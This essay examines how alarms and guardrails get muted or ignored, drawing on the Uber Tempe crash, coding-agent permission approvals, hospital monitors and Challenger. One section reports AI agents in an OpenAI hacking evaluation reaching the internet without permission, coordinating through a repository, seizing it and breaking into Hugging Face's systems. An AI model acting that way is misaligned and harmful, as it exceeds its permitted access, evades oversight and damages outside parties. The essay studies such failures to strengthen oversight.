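Engineers can design a system's response to an alarm so that it mutes the alarm. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

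The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and then often predicted that she would stay where she was. The constant switching was a sign that no hypothesis fitted.

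The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause during which the car did not brake while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began, only 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

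The pause probably mattered far less than the four seconds of inconsistent classification before the emergency. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit, braking for the full 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this was the company's own assessment of a crash its engineers had already studied.

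The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The contributing factors the board listed included Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had weakened the car's automatic response because it assumed the operator would step in, but she was less likely to do so because the car usually drove well.

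The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, but for a different reason. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with the self-driving system, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

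### Approving by habit

Coding agents give a more direct measurement of human attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands, and an earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the same agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse it, although plans may contain more to object to.

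Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the company's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

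These figures need some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the requests with its classifier, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the decline. But a drop from 17% to 5% is what habituation would produce, and even 17% is poor protection against obviously dangerous commands.

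The testers also added little as a second check, catching only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If a guardrail sends its doubtful cases to an operator, its designers can't count on the operator to catch what it missed, at least when each case arrives as one more request to approve.

Users also switched the requests off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the checks. When an alarm interrupts people too often, they may stop reading it and then remove it.

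### An alert that did not stop the run

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report describes earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicate with other agents through a software repository, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

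On 5 July, after the repository had failed, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the repository offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

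The responders investigated both alerts, and the report does not blame the number of alarms, so this was not alarm fatigue of the kind seen in hospitals. On 27 June, they found the source of the activity and treated that as enough to let it continue. Similarly, an operator at the water plant might trace the strange pressure pattern to a particular valve and allow the restart without asking what else the valve might do.

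### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance* in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage them, but boosters came back from several flights with damaged rings. Each time, engineers examined the damage, found reasons to accept the risk, and the next shuttle flew safely. They came to expect damage that had once contradicted the design. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed and all seven crew members died.

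In Vaughan's explanation, the engineers and managers largely followed their procedures, and each decision was reasonable if one accepted the decision before it. The moving 30-day threshold automates this pattern by judging each month's misfit against the previous month's, without anyone checking whether the first shift was acceptable.

Each time people ignore an alarm without harm, they become more willing to ignore it again. Suppose the plant's operators mute the misfit alarm and restart the pump 20 times without a burst. This is weak evidence that restarts are safe, so they understand the risk little better than they did on the first day. If the true probability of a burst were 0.05 on each restart, more than twice the harm threshold, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 restarts without a burst.

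### When tuning is right

Thresholds sometimes need to change. When real misfits are rare, most alarms are false even if the check is accurate, and refusing to tune the alarm makes people more likely to bypass it. False alarms can also cause harm directly. According to the NTSB, Uber's test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, but a car that braked hard for imaginary hazards would add to the number. Uber had good reason to want fewer false alarms, but it made a mistake by suppressing the response without making sure that something else would take its place.

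The intensive care patient with 211 alarms an hour needed different alarm settings. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the heart rate limit to 150 and made the atrial fibrillation alarm a silent message. Like raising a misfit threshold until its alarm stops, this would have reduced the noise by changing the settings. But the staff knew why the alarm kept sounding, the change would have applied to only one patient, and a further rise in heart rate would still have set it off.

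Better detection is preferable where possible because it can remove false alarms without making the system less sensitive. One patient, who produced 45% of the judged alarms, had weak signals in the limb leads but an adequate one in the chest lead. Drew and colleagues argue that a program using all the leads would have avoided the problem. Only a third of the patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on, and leaving it off for the others caused more false alarms. The equivalent at the plant is to correct the heating schedule in all four hypotheses and leave the threshold alone.

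Some hospitals have reported large reductions in alarms without a measured increase in harm, but such results can easily miss a rare failure. In the San Francisco data, only 12 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, lasted at least 30 seconds, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. These 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. Even if a new setting had caught all 12, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

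### Safeguards on changing an alarm

Requiring people to explain a persistent misfit before they mute it addresses the central problem most directly. OpenAI adopted a strict version of this rule after the July intrusion. If a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default when nobody is sure. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show the alert was false. OpenAI has published no results on how well the rule works.

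The rule is practical only if alarms are fairly rare. At half an hour per alarm, the group of plants that had 100 false alarms a day would need 50 hours of investigation daily. Staff would soon look for quick explanations, and "sensor noise" is always available. An explanation should therefore be accepted only if it predicts new entries, including the ordinary ones, better than the old hypotheses did, and the guardrail must recalculate the harm bound with it. Widening the noise to 0.3 bar would fail this test because it would make predictions of the ordinary readings worse.

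Replaying past true alarms before changing an alarm system is the safeguard with the most evidence behind it. Anthropic replayed its 52 real cases of overstepping to measure how many actions its classifier missed because of the second stage. For a later change, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which tested the revised classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught, which would have gone unnoticed without the replay.

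These tests show that replay can measure how many true alarms a change would silence, but they don't show that it stops organizations from accepting that loss. Replay also needs many cases. If a plant has had five true alarms and all five still sound after the change, the new miss rate could be as high as 45%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 true alarms without a miss. A small plant would have to borrow cases from other plants or simulate them. A record of true alarms also contains only the misfits that the alarm detected, so replay can't test the kinds it has always missed.

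An override can also expire, so that an alarm muted for a day returns unless someone renews the override. This stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect, as happens with a "don't ask again" button. Anthropic takes a related approach when its classifier is on, suspending users' broadest standing rules so that the commands they cover are checked again. Neither approach has been tested separately as a remedy for tuning out. With expiry, each renewal becomes another request to approve, and the permission figures suggest that people would approve it routinely. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, as would limiting the number of renewals.

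Another proposal is to record every threshold change and require approval from someone whose work isn't disrupted by refusals. A plant manager who must keep the town supplied with water is under pressure to accept a higher threshold. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division at the time of the Tempe crash, according to Fortune. The NTSB criticized the unit's safety culture, but one crash can't show that an independent approver would have prevented it. The Joint Commission recommends a related arrangement for hospitals, with written guidelines on when staff may change alarm limits and a team from several professions to review them, but it cites no trial of either.

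An approver who is unaffected by refusals may reject every proposed threshold change, and operators may then bypass the guardrail. It would be better to show the approver both the false alarms and the missed faults, and to compare each proposed threshold with both the original and the current one. The tenth consecutive increase of 10% would then appear as a proposal to raise the threshold to about 2.6 times its original value.

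Hospitals have long used graded alarms, with mixed results. The San Francisco monitors had four levels, from a silent message to a continuous sound for a crisis, and the silent levels kept about 85% of alarms from making a noise. The remaining 15% still came to 187 per bed per day, partly because the hospital had raised one kind of slow abnormal rhythm from a silent message to an audible warning. The monitors sounded that warning 4,361 times in a month, although treatment guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm even when the alarm is true. Grading helps only if each level calls for a different action. At the plant, the graded bound and the veto could serve as the two upper levels, with only a log entry for mild misfit.

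The permission experiment also suggests a way to test whether people still respond. With the pump safely disconnected, the plant could occasionally feed the guardrail a simulated log containing a known fault and record whether the operator approves the restart. If operators approve most of these restarts, the plant should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, even if it controls the threshold carefully.
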